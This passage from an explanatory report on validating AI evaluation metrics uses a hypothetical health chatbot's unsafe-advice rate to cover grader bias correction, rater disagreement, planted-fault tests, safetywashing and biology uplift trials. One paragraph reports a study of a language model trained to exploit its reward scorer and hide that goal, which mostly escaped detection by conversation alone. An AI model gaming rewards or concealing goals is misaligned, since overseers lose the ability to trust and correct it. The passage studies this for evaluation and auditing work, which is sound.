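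For the chatbot, this is (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.70, or 8.6%. More than half of the 64 flagged conversations were probably safe.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model graders and show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With this grader, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The correction still works if unsafe advice is more common in the labelled sample than in the test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

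The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks, because the company estimated the sensitivity from 40 conversations and the specificity from 160. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way, even if every conversation is independent. Over half of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. If the 400 test conversations are clustered as in the previous section, the margin grows to about 12 points. Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to split a labelling budget, which for this grader is about 3.7 safe conversations for every unsafe one. The company's split of 160 to 40 is already close to that, so changing it would barely narrow the margin.

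The margin would have been smaller, about 4 points, if the company had ignored the grader and the clinicians had labelled 200 conversations drawn at random from the same kinds of scenario as the test. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% to beat the same number of human labels, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are unsafe. At the chatbot's true rate of unsafe outputs, by the same formula, both would have to be about 94%. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

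A third option is to combine the two kinds of label. In prediction-powered inference, the company starts from the clinicians' unsafe rate in a random sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's rate on the whole test and its rate on that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares a refined version of this method, PPI++, with the Rogan-Gladen formula and finds PPI++ more precise. With 200 clinician labels and this grader, the margin would fall from 3.9 points to 3.3 at best, so the company would gain little from its grader for a single release decision. The grader becomes attractive when engineers want to score a new version every week and the clinicians cannot keep up, but the correction is also most likely to go wrong in that situation.

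### When the correction fails

The formula gives an impossible negative corrected rate whenever this grader's reading is below 10%, because a grader with a specificity of 0.90 should flag 10% of safe conversations even if the chatbot never errs. Small samples can easily produce such a reading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case among AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The grader, which caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns that people had identified, reported no faults in one batch. No correction can turn that zero into a useful estimate, so anyone who gets a 0% fault rate from such a grader needs human labels before drawing conclusions.

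The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. The chatbot's grader has a *J* of 0.70. Because the formula divides by *J*, a low *J* magnifies every other error.

The most serious failure comes from reusing one set of error rates for different systems. Suppose engineers retrain the chatbot and it starts adding caveats to its advice. The true unsafe rate stays at 8.6%, but the caveats make the grader less likely to flag advice as unsafe, so its sensitivity falls to 0.60 and its specificity rises to 0.95. The share of advice it flags drops from 16% to 9.7%. If the company applies the old error rates, the corrected rate comes out slightly below zero, as though retraining had removed all the unsafe advice. The risk is greater if the engineers trained the new version to score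 well with this grader.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real language models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions with an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
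|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected grader labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected labels favoured the wrong model. The shared correction made this mistake two to three times as large, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3 (*J* = 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (*J* = 0.38 and 0.53). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the grader the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the winner's lead.

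Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each system and treating a clear difference as a warning. Finding no difference is weaker evidence. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the graders' error rates looked similar for both, yet with the shared correction Gemma 3 still appeared to be 6 to 9 points behind. Clinicians should therefore label some of the chatbot's conversations from every version the company wants to compare. If they can't, the company should make a weaker claim about which version is safer.

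Evaluators often have to assume constant error rates on a much larger scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers make a similar point. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study used these figures to correct the model's labels for 65,704 pairs. The specificity estimate is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty, and it lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

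### When experts have good reason to disagree

All of this assumes that each conversation has one correct label. Suppose a user mentions mild chest pain after exercise, and the chatbot says it is probably a pulled muscle but the user should see a doctor if the pain gets worse. A clinician could reasonably call that response safe or unsafe. If ten clinicians each had to choose one label, perhaps seven would choose "safe" and three "unsafe".

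A count of seven "safe" labels and three "unsafe" ones can come from two very different situations. In one, three clinicians are sure that the advice is unsafe and seven are sure that it is safe. In the other, all ten think that either label is defensible, and seven happened to choose "safe". A cautious company might want to treat the conversation as unsafe in the second case, since every clinician accepts that label, but it can't distinguish the two cases from the forced choices alone.

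Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that forced choices cannot reveal which situation applies unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right. They instead let raters select every label they consider reasonable (a "response set"), then compare the share of people who include each label with the share of the grader's runs that include it.

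One study tested nine commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. It chose the best grader by several measures of agreement with people, then tested how well that grader filtered out bad content and estimated how common it was. Graders chosen by forced-choice agreement, where raters pick a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets, where raters pick every answer they consider reasonable. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best by response sets.

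These results depend partly on simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced choices by people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had measured in the language models. For judging whether a summary was fluent, it ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. When the assumed probability for people was below about 0.2, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. So the 31% is a worst case for the choice of grader, and a typical loss may be much smaller.

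Their first recommendation takes little work. It is to write instructions for resolving doubtful cases, or to add a "maybe" option with a clear definition. The chatbot's company has already faced one such case, when it had to decide whether failing to send a user with chest pain to hospital counts as unsafe. If instructions cannot resolve a case, raters should give response sets. If the company already has forced-choice labels, it can collect both kinds of label for a small subset of items and estimate the relationship between them. In the experiments, 100 items labelled both ways were enough to choose graders almost as well as with full response sets.

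### The assumptions behind model graders

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language-model graders before checking four assumptions: that the models can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money. The margins above bear on the last assumption, because a cheap grader that needs 200 clinician labels to correct it may cost more than it saves.

Researchers usually validate a grader by checking that its scores correlate with human scores on an established dataset, but these datasets often have vague criteria that annotators interpreted differently. In SummEval, a popular dataset of rated news summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies used the same human scores to validate graders that rated summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with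 a different definition of fluency. A high correlation then shows that two loosely related procedures rank summaries similarly, but not that either one measures fluency.

On the second assumption, Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. This part of the argument will become outdated because it draws on older models, but the problem with human labels will remain however capable the graders become. Their position paper relies on commonly cited work, so it shows that these faults occur but not how often.

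Caban claims that faults in evaluations of AI agents multiply across three layers, which are generating the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. If these layers retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", Caban argues, the whole evaluation retains at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%.

Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it does not hold as a bound. Suppose the three figures are the shares of test items that each layer handles properly. If the faults fall on the same items, up to 70% of items could be sound at every layer. If they fall on different items, it could be as few as 25%. The product is right only when faults are independent. Caban allows for dependence in only one direction, warning that biases shared between layers would make 42% too optimistic. It is also unclear whether the layers' figures can be multiplied at all, since one might be a share of flawed tasks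 and another a kappa.

Caban applied the model to five configurations of well-known agent benchmarks but could not quantify the judging layer for any of them. Three of the four benchmarks scored results with a fixed rule, so there was no second rater to compare. The fourth partly used a language model, but nobody had published a comparison of its scores with human ones. Evaluators could collect the missing evidence, because people can check a rule's scores just as the clinicians checked the chatbot's grader.

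Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents provides stronger evidence. In 26 of the papers, the researchers reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban and three language models coded the papers independently, and their codes agreed well on this point (alpha 0.83). Caban also found that about 80% of the papers had a missing, incomplete or unsuitable measure, but this finding is less certain because the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular failures, so neither result describes the field as a whole.

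### Good agreement on one task may not transfer

A company can't safely skip validation by choosing a grader that did well elsewhere, because a grader's performance can vary between subjects and benchmarks. Fiedler found that when Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's answers on a single benchmark, its *J* was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to beat human-only labelling on AlpacaEval but not on Chatbot Arena.

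Judging research is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs, a guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%. Every other model scored within that range.

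Baig and colleagues had difficulty getting usable labels. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all judgements but 68% for those a researcher held with strong confidence. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions they were sure of. Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points, which raised estimated agreement to 77%.

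The 77% and the 60% thus describe pairs on which an expert saw a clear winner, and are weak evidence about closer comparisons. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes, however. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

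Baig and colleagues found that some of the most capable models available at the time performed near chance, so the health company cannot assume that a more capable model will be a better grader. Before switching, it should run the new model on the 200 conversations its clinicians have already labelled, which takes minutes and needs no new work from them.

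## Testing whether the score tracks the property

The unsafe-advice rate can be a poor guide to the chatbot's safety even if the grader agrees perfectly with the clinicians, because the grader only labels the conversations it receives. The scenarios may not expose a dangerous fault, or patients may use the advice in ways no tester foresaw. The company can look for such problems by deliberately changing the chatbot's safety to see whether the rate moves, comparing the rate with other measures, and checking what people do after using the chatbot.

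### Planting a fault

In a known-answer test, evaluators apply a metric to systems whose differences they already know. For the chatbot, a script could replace a random share of the replies with dangerous ones that clinicians wrote. The grader catches 80% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, so its reading should be 10% plus 0.70 times the true unsafe rate:

| Replies replaced | True unsafe rate | Expected reading |
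|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 16% |
| One in eight, with dangerous replies | 20% | 24% |
| One in three, with dangerous replies | 39% | 37% |
| All, with safe replies | 0% | 10% |

If replacing one reply in eight with a faulty one raised the measured rate only from 16% to 17%, the grader would be catching about a quarter of the planted faults. The company should run the test separately for each indicator, since a grader that recognises an overdose may miss a dangerous combination of medicines. It should also make changes that should not affect the rate, such as giving the same advice in a politer tone. If the rate changes anyway, it is measuring something besides safety.

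Replacing replies tests only the grader. To test the scenarios as well, engineers have to alter the chatbot and see whether ordinary test conversations reveal the fault. If they make it ignore interactions between medicines, the true rate can rise by at most 5 points and the measured rate by about 3.5, because only 20 of the 400 conversations test for those interactions. That is less than the 3.7-point margin in the earlier comparison of two versions, so the company could easily fail to notice that a chatbot had completely lost the ability to account for interactions.

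Known-answer tests fit Borsboom and colleagues' causal view of validity because evaluators vary the attribute themselves and don't have to infer its effect on the score from a correlation.

Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions used such tests early on. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. Some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the classifiers had learned.

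*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) examined the metrics that researchers use to score saliency maps. One common approach is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Researchers calculated these metrics in different ways, which could change the results substantially. The metrics were also inconsistent from image to image, so a ranking of explanation methods based on them could be untrustworthy. Tomsett and colleagues could show that the metrics were unreliable, but they couldn't compare the scores with right answers because nobody knew how much each pixel really mattered.

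Researchers can plant a fault in a model so that they know the right answer when they test a metric on it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known quirks in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this goal. They asked four teams who did not know the goal to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. The study tested audits rather than a metric, and one planted goal and four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed. But it shows that a harmful goal can stay hidden from people who only talk to a model, which is all that the chatbot's testers do.

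Planted faults tend to be cruder than natural ones. A script that doubles every dose produces errors that any grader should catch, but a real chatbot is more likely to recommend a normal adult dose to someone whose kidneys cannot clear it. Retraining can also change more than the engineers intended. If the altered chatbot becomes curt as well as dangerous, the grader may be reacting to its tone. The company can reduce both problems by reinstating faults that clinicians found in earlier versions and by reading a sample of the altered conversations. Even so, passing a known-answer test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a metric that misses a crude fault will probably miss subtle ones too.

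### Comparing different measures

Evaluators often can't plant the fault, or don't know what form it takes, but they can still check how the score relates to other scores. Dell and Rambachan trace this approach to Cronbach and Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that researchers validate a construct through a "nomological network", a set of predictions, drawn from theory, about what the construct should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be. No single prediction can show that a measure is right, but each one narrows the set of plausible measures. If a prediction fails, the theory may be wrong instead of the measure.

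Bean and colleagues describe a metric as having convergent and discriminant validity if it correlates with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena. In practice, "only" is too strict. Safer chatbots may also write more clearly, for example because their makers took more care over everything. A safety score should still correlate more strongly with other tests of safety than with tests of clear writing.

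Campbell and Fiske introduced a way to compare them in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Evaluators measure at least two properties with at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. Suppose the health company collects replies from 60 chatbots, including rivals' products and old versions of its own. The grader and a panel of clinicians each score every chatbot for safety and for readability, with these correlations:

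| | Grader: safety | Grader: readability | Clinicians: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: readability | 0.70 | | |
| Clinicians: safety | 0.45 | 0.20 | |
| Clinicians: readability | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The grader's safety scores correlate with the clinicians' at 0.45, but with its own readability scores at 0.70. Campbell and Fiske's method requires the correlation between two measures of the same property to be higher than the correlations between different properties, so the grader does not meet this requirement.

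The best explanation for these correlations is that the grader rewards fluent writing. Its safety scores follow the clinicians' readability scores (0.55, bottom row) more closely than the clinicians' safety scores. A real link between readability and safety is a less likely explanation, because the clinicians scored both properties too and their scores had a correlation of only 0.20. If the grader were generous to some chatbots whatever it was judging, that could explain the 0.70 correlation between its own safety and readability scores, but not the 0.55, because those readability scores came from the clinicians.

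Random error in the scores also lowers correlations, so the company should check how much of the disagreement it could explain. The highest correlation that two imperfect measures can be expected to show is:

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the grader's safety scores have a reliability of 0.95 and the clinicians' have 0.70, the highest correlation to expect between them is 0.82. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.82 gives 0.55, an estimate of the correlation without random error, at which the grader and clinicians would still disagree about a lot.

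With 30 chatbots, the gap between 0.45 and 0.70 could easily be chance, and it takes about 55 to make that unlikely. A company with only a few versions of one product therefore can't use this method. A second language model couldn't replace the clinicians either, because it might also give fluent writing higher scores.

A known-answer test can confirm the diagnosis. Editors smooth the prose of the replies the grader flagged, without changing the advice, and run the grader again. If many of the flags disappear, the company has direct evidence that style affects the labels. It could then have one model extract the advice from each reply as a plain list, have another grade only the list, and repeat the test to see whether that helped.

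### Safety scores that follow capability

Like readability, general capability can contaminate a safety score, and it affects many published benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many language models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then correlated this capability score with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

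Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". Even for a single property, the correlation depended heavily on the metric. For calibration, the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration, correlated closely with capability, but a metric that measures only the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy did not.

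However, some safety properties should improve with capability, so a high correlation does not prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A chatbot that knows more about medicines should recommend fewer overdoses, and an unsafe-advice rate that did not fall as that knowledge grew would be suspicious. Ren and colleagues' argument is mainly about where safety research is needed and who can take credit for progress, and it is stronger on those questions than as a general test of validity. For the health company, the useful comparison is between chatbots of similar capability. If two versions both score 90% on a medical exam, but clinicians find unsafe advice in 4% of the first version's conversations and 12% of the second's, a good safety metric should give the first version a better score.

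Making that comparison across hundreds of models requires a statistical model that separates capability from everything else. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes one. It starts from the latent factor model that psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests, in which a few unobserved capabilities explain the scores on many tasks:

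score on a task = (loading 1 × capability 1) + (loading 2 × capability 2) + … + error

A loading measures how strongly a task depends on a capability. High loadings for two mathematics tests on the same capability are convergent evidence, while a low loading for a history test on that capability is discriminant evidence. The error term accounts for quirks of a single task, such as confusing instructions.

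Language models differ from people in having a known size, the number of parameters that engineers adjust in training, which strongly affects nearly every score. Kearns argues that earlier analyses mistook size for a capability. Ilić and Gignac, for example, had found an "Artificial General Ability" that accounted for 66% of the variance in benchmark results. Kearns therefore adds a second equation:

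capability = *w* × log(size) + the model's own deviation

Here *w* is the effect of size on that capability. A transformation of the scores also accounts for guessing on multiple-choice questions and for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as size increases.

Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. The new model produced three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest factor had high loadings from tasks such as counting objects, the second from tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third from tasks that require keeping track of several changes.

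In Kearns's thesis, transforming the scores split the dominant factor into three even without including size. The three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. Adding size improved two indices that penalise complexity but made the usual measures of fit slightly worse. These results suggest that the transformation showed the dominant factor to be an illusion, although Kearns credits the inclusion of size.

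The model's predictions also give only weak support. Kearns held out each task in turn and used capabilities estimated from the other tasks to predict the scores of the best-performing fifth of models. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant, and a single task accounted for about 70% of it.

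For safety metrics, the approach is still only a proposal, because Kearns tested no safety benchmarks and used only multiple-choice tasks. The statistical model also requires the size of every system, which developers of commercial models often keep secret. Its first equation could still help a company that has results for many chatbots on several measures of safety and several of general ability. If the safety measures share a factor after the analysis accounts for capability, a safety score can measure that factor. If they don't, the company should report the measures separately.

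### Benchmark scores and a laboratory trial

Measures can agree with one another without predicting real-world outcomes. Predictive evidence compares a score with an outcome, and an instructive recent example comes from biology. By mid-2025, the leading language models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Policymakers worried that the models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. The benchmarks tested models on their own, so they did not measure what people could do with a model's help.

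*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested the claim directly. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose the models for their benchmark scores and used them without safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers did not give them protocols or tell them which materials to use.

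| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rates assumed in planning, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further, and a larger share of them than of those without AI succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored.

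The trial shows that a model can beat experts on a benchmark without enabling most novices to do the work. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, so their true success rate is plausibly below about 13%, well short of the 40% in the plan. AI may still have made a difference, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the AI group's success rate on the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, which includes the 2.1-fold improvement the planners had assumed.

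The trial also does not show that benchmark scores are useless for predicting how much a model helps. It supplies one data point on that question, because participants could switch freely between models and Hong and colleagues compared having AI with not having it. Testing predictive validity would require assigning people to models with low, middling and high scores and checking whether the higher-scoring models helped more.

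### Why the benchmark and the trial disagreed

What is wrong with the benchmarks depends on which explanation is correct. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models badly, though those who used them more did no better at cell culture. Some skills are also hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

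Difficulty in asking questions cannot be the full explanation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology benchmarks at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. AI did not improve their results on one benchmark of long-form virology questions, but it consistently improved them on the others. So novices can get useful answers from a model when someone has already framed the question, whereas in the laboratory they had to work out the question themselves.

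Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models were frequently wrong, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This suggests that the benchmark scores overstated the quality of the models' advice, at least for the questions that novices ask. If the advice had been good and participants had failed only for lack of hands-on skill, the benchmarks would have measured the quality of advice correctly, and people would just have read too much into the scores. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 advise better, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result.

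A closer precedent for the health company is *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what they should do. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The chatbot's unsafe-advice rate also comes from conversations with people pretending to be patients, so it may also fail to predict failures with real ones.

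### Running a trial as a check on the metric

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as studies that measure how AI affects people's performance compared with the status quo, usually in a randomised controlled trial. NIST published draft practices for running these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adopts a standard social science framework of four kinds of validity and adds a principle on transparency and repeatability. The biology trial illustrates each of them.

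- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data can support the conclusion. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people for the success rates they expected, but the true rates were much lower. They suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline.
- Internal validity concerns whether AI caused the difference. The organisers blocked AI tools for the control group, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI tools for help, but excluding them changed no conclusions.
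- Construct validity depended on the choice of outcome. Counting completed workflows showed no benefit, whereas counting steps showed a modest one. The trial also split the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them.
- External validity was limited, because most participants were undergraduates and two new models came out before the trial ended.
- Transparency concerns whether others can check the work. Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance and registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They also lowered the success threshold for one task after the study but before that point, and reported the change.

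For the chatbot, the company could give volunteers written cases in which clinicians have agreed on the right action, such as calling an ambulance. Some volunteers would use the chatbot, and the rest would use whatever they normally use. The company would then compare the share in each group who choose a dangerous action. If that share were 10% without the chatbot and 5% with it, the company would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

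That trial would validate the chatbot. To validate the unsafe-advice rate, the company would have to test several versions of the chatbot with different rates and see whether people using the versions with higher rates made more dangerous choices. It can include a bad version because the cases are invented and the volunteers won't take any medication. But volunteers imagining a chest pain may be calmer, or more careless, than people with a real one.

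### Harms too rare to observe

Some harms are too rare to appear in any affordable trial. Suppose the company wants to know whether the chatbot gives a potentially fatal reply in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. If evaluators see no such replies in *n* independent test conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The company would therefore need about 300,000 test conversations with no potentially fatal replies, and clinicians would have to read the roughly 30,000 that the grader wrongly flagged.

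The company can instead break the harm into steps and estimate each one. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves medicines that are dangerous together, the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 5% of those, 20% of users act on it, and 10% of those who do are seriously injured:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1 serious injury per million conversations

Test conversations provide evidence only for the 5% figure. The other three have to come from usage records, trials with volunteers and medical research. If each of the four figures could be off by a factor of three in either direction and the errors are independent, the result could be off by a factor of about nine. If all four are too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 81 per million. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which step most needs evidence than for producing a number to publish.

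Near misses are another substitute. Moderate overdoses are common enough to count, and if they have the same causes as fatal ones, a chatbot version with fewer moderate overdoses should also have fewer fatal ones. This may not hold if engineers train the chatbot to be careful with the common painkillers that cause most moderate overdoses but leave it just as dangerous with a rarely mentioned heart drug.

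Known-answer tests are especially valuable here because they don't require waiting for harm. Clinicians can write 300 potentially fatal replies, covering many medicines and phrasings, and insert them into ordinary conversations. If the grader catches all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 replies of that kind. The company would then very likely notice such a reply in testing, though the test doesn't measure how often the chatbot produces them.

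In biology, even the laboratory trial was a stand-in for a real attack, which nobody would stage as an experiment. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. Even if a benchmark predicted success in their trial, evaluators would need a separate argument connecting the trial's tasks to an attack. The health company has the same problem with deaths. It may be able to show that its rate predicts dangerous choices in written cases, but it would have to rely on clinical judgement to link those choices to deaths, and it should say so wherever it reports the rate.

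## What audits of published metrics have found

The health company could avoid much of this work by adopting a published benchmark whose developers had already done it. Researchers have checked how often developers do this work, some by reading the papers that introduce benchmarks and others by trying to break the benchmarks.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini to screen out off-topic papers, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of the remaining 522. Each selected paper had to introduce a new benchmark, or substantially change an existing one, and report how language models performed on it.

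One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's phenomenon (the audit's term for the construct), task, metric and claims.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some test items by random or stratified sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
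| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned phenomena that people define in conflicting ways. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often had this problem because they measured qualities such as "harmlessness".

Sampling was weaker. In 12.3% of the papers, the developers used only readily available datasets, which can distort a score in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

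The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes developers who only argued that their design reflected what users want. Fewer than a third compared their results with a more realistic setting, and that kind of comparison is closer to the predictive evidence the health company needs.

The audit also has measurement error. A second reviewer coded 46 randomly chosen papers, and the average kappa was 0.52, using a version that assumes chance answers are spread evenly over the options. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to about 76% agreement, as expected if each reviewer independently made mistakes on about 14% of papers. Applying the correction used for the chatbot's grader would lower the share of papers with statistical comparisons from 16% to about 3% and raise the share with definitions from 78% to 89%. The true corrections are probably smaller, because a reviewer can fairly easily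 see whether a paper reports a statistical test. But random coding mistakes would not explain why so few papers seemed to report one.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Applied to the chatbot, they would look like this:

| Recommendation | What it would mean for the unsafe-advice rate |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what counts as harmful advice and what does not |
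| Measure only the phenomenon | Check that a required reply format does not affect the rate |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample scenarios from the full range of patients' questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If scenarios come from a medical exam, explain how exam questions differ from patients' |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some scenarios secret, in case a model sees the others in training |
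| Compare models statistically | Report the sample size and the margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Read the flagged replies and look for causes unrelated to safety |
| Justify validity | Explain each step from the definition to the score, including the weak ones |

Error analysis probably gives the most evidence for the least work. The rate is measuring roughly what it should if most of the flagged replies contain a dangerous dose or false reassurance, but not if most are only curt. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on the checklist, and suggest that developers publish the completed checklist with a reason for each item they skipped.

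### Scoring faults in agent benchmarks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked tests of AI agents for bugs in the scoring code that reading a paper would not reveal. They collected 17 benchmarks that major AI developers used or that had won awards at conferences, drew up a checklist, and applied it to ten of them.

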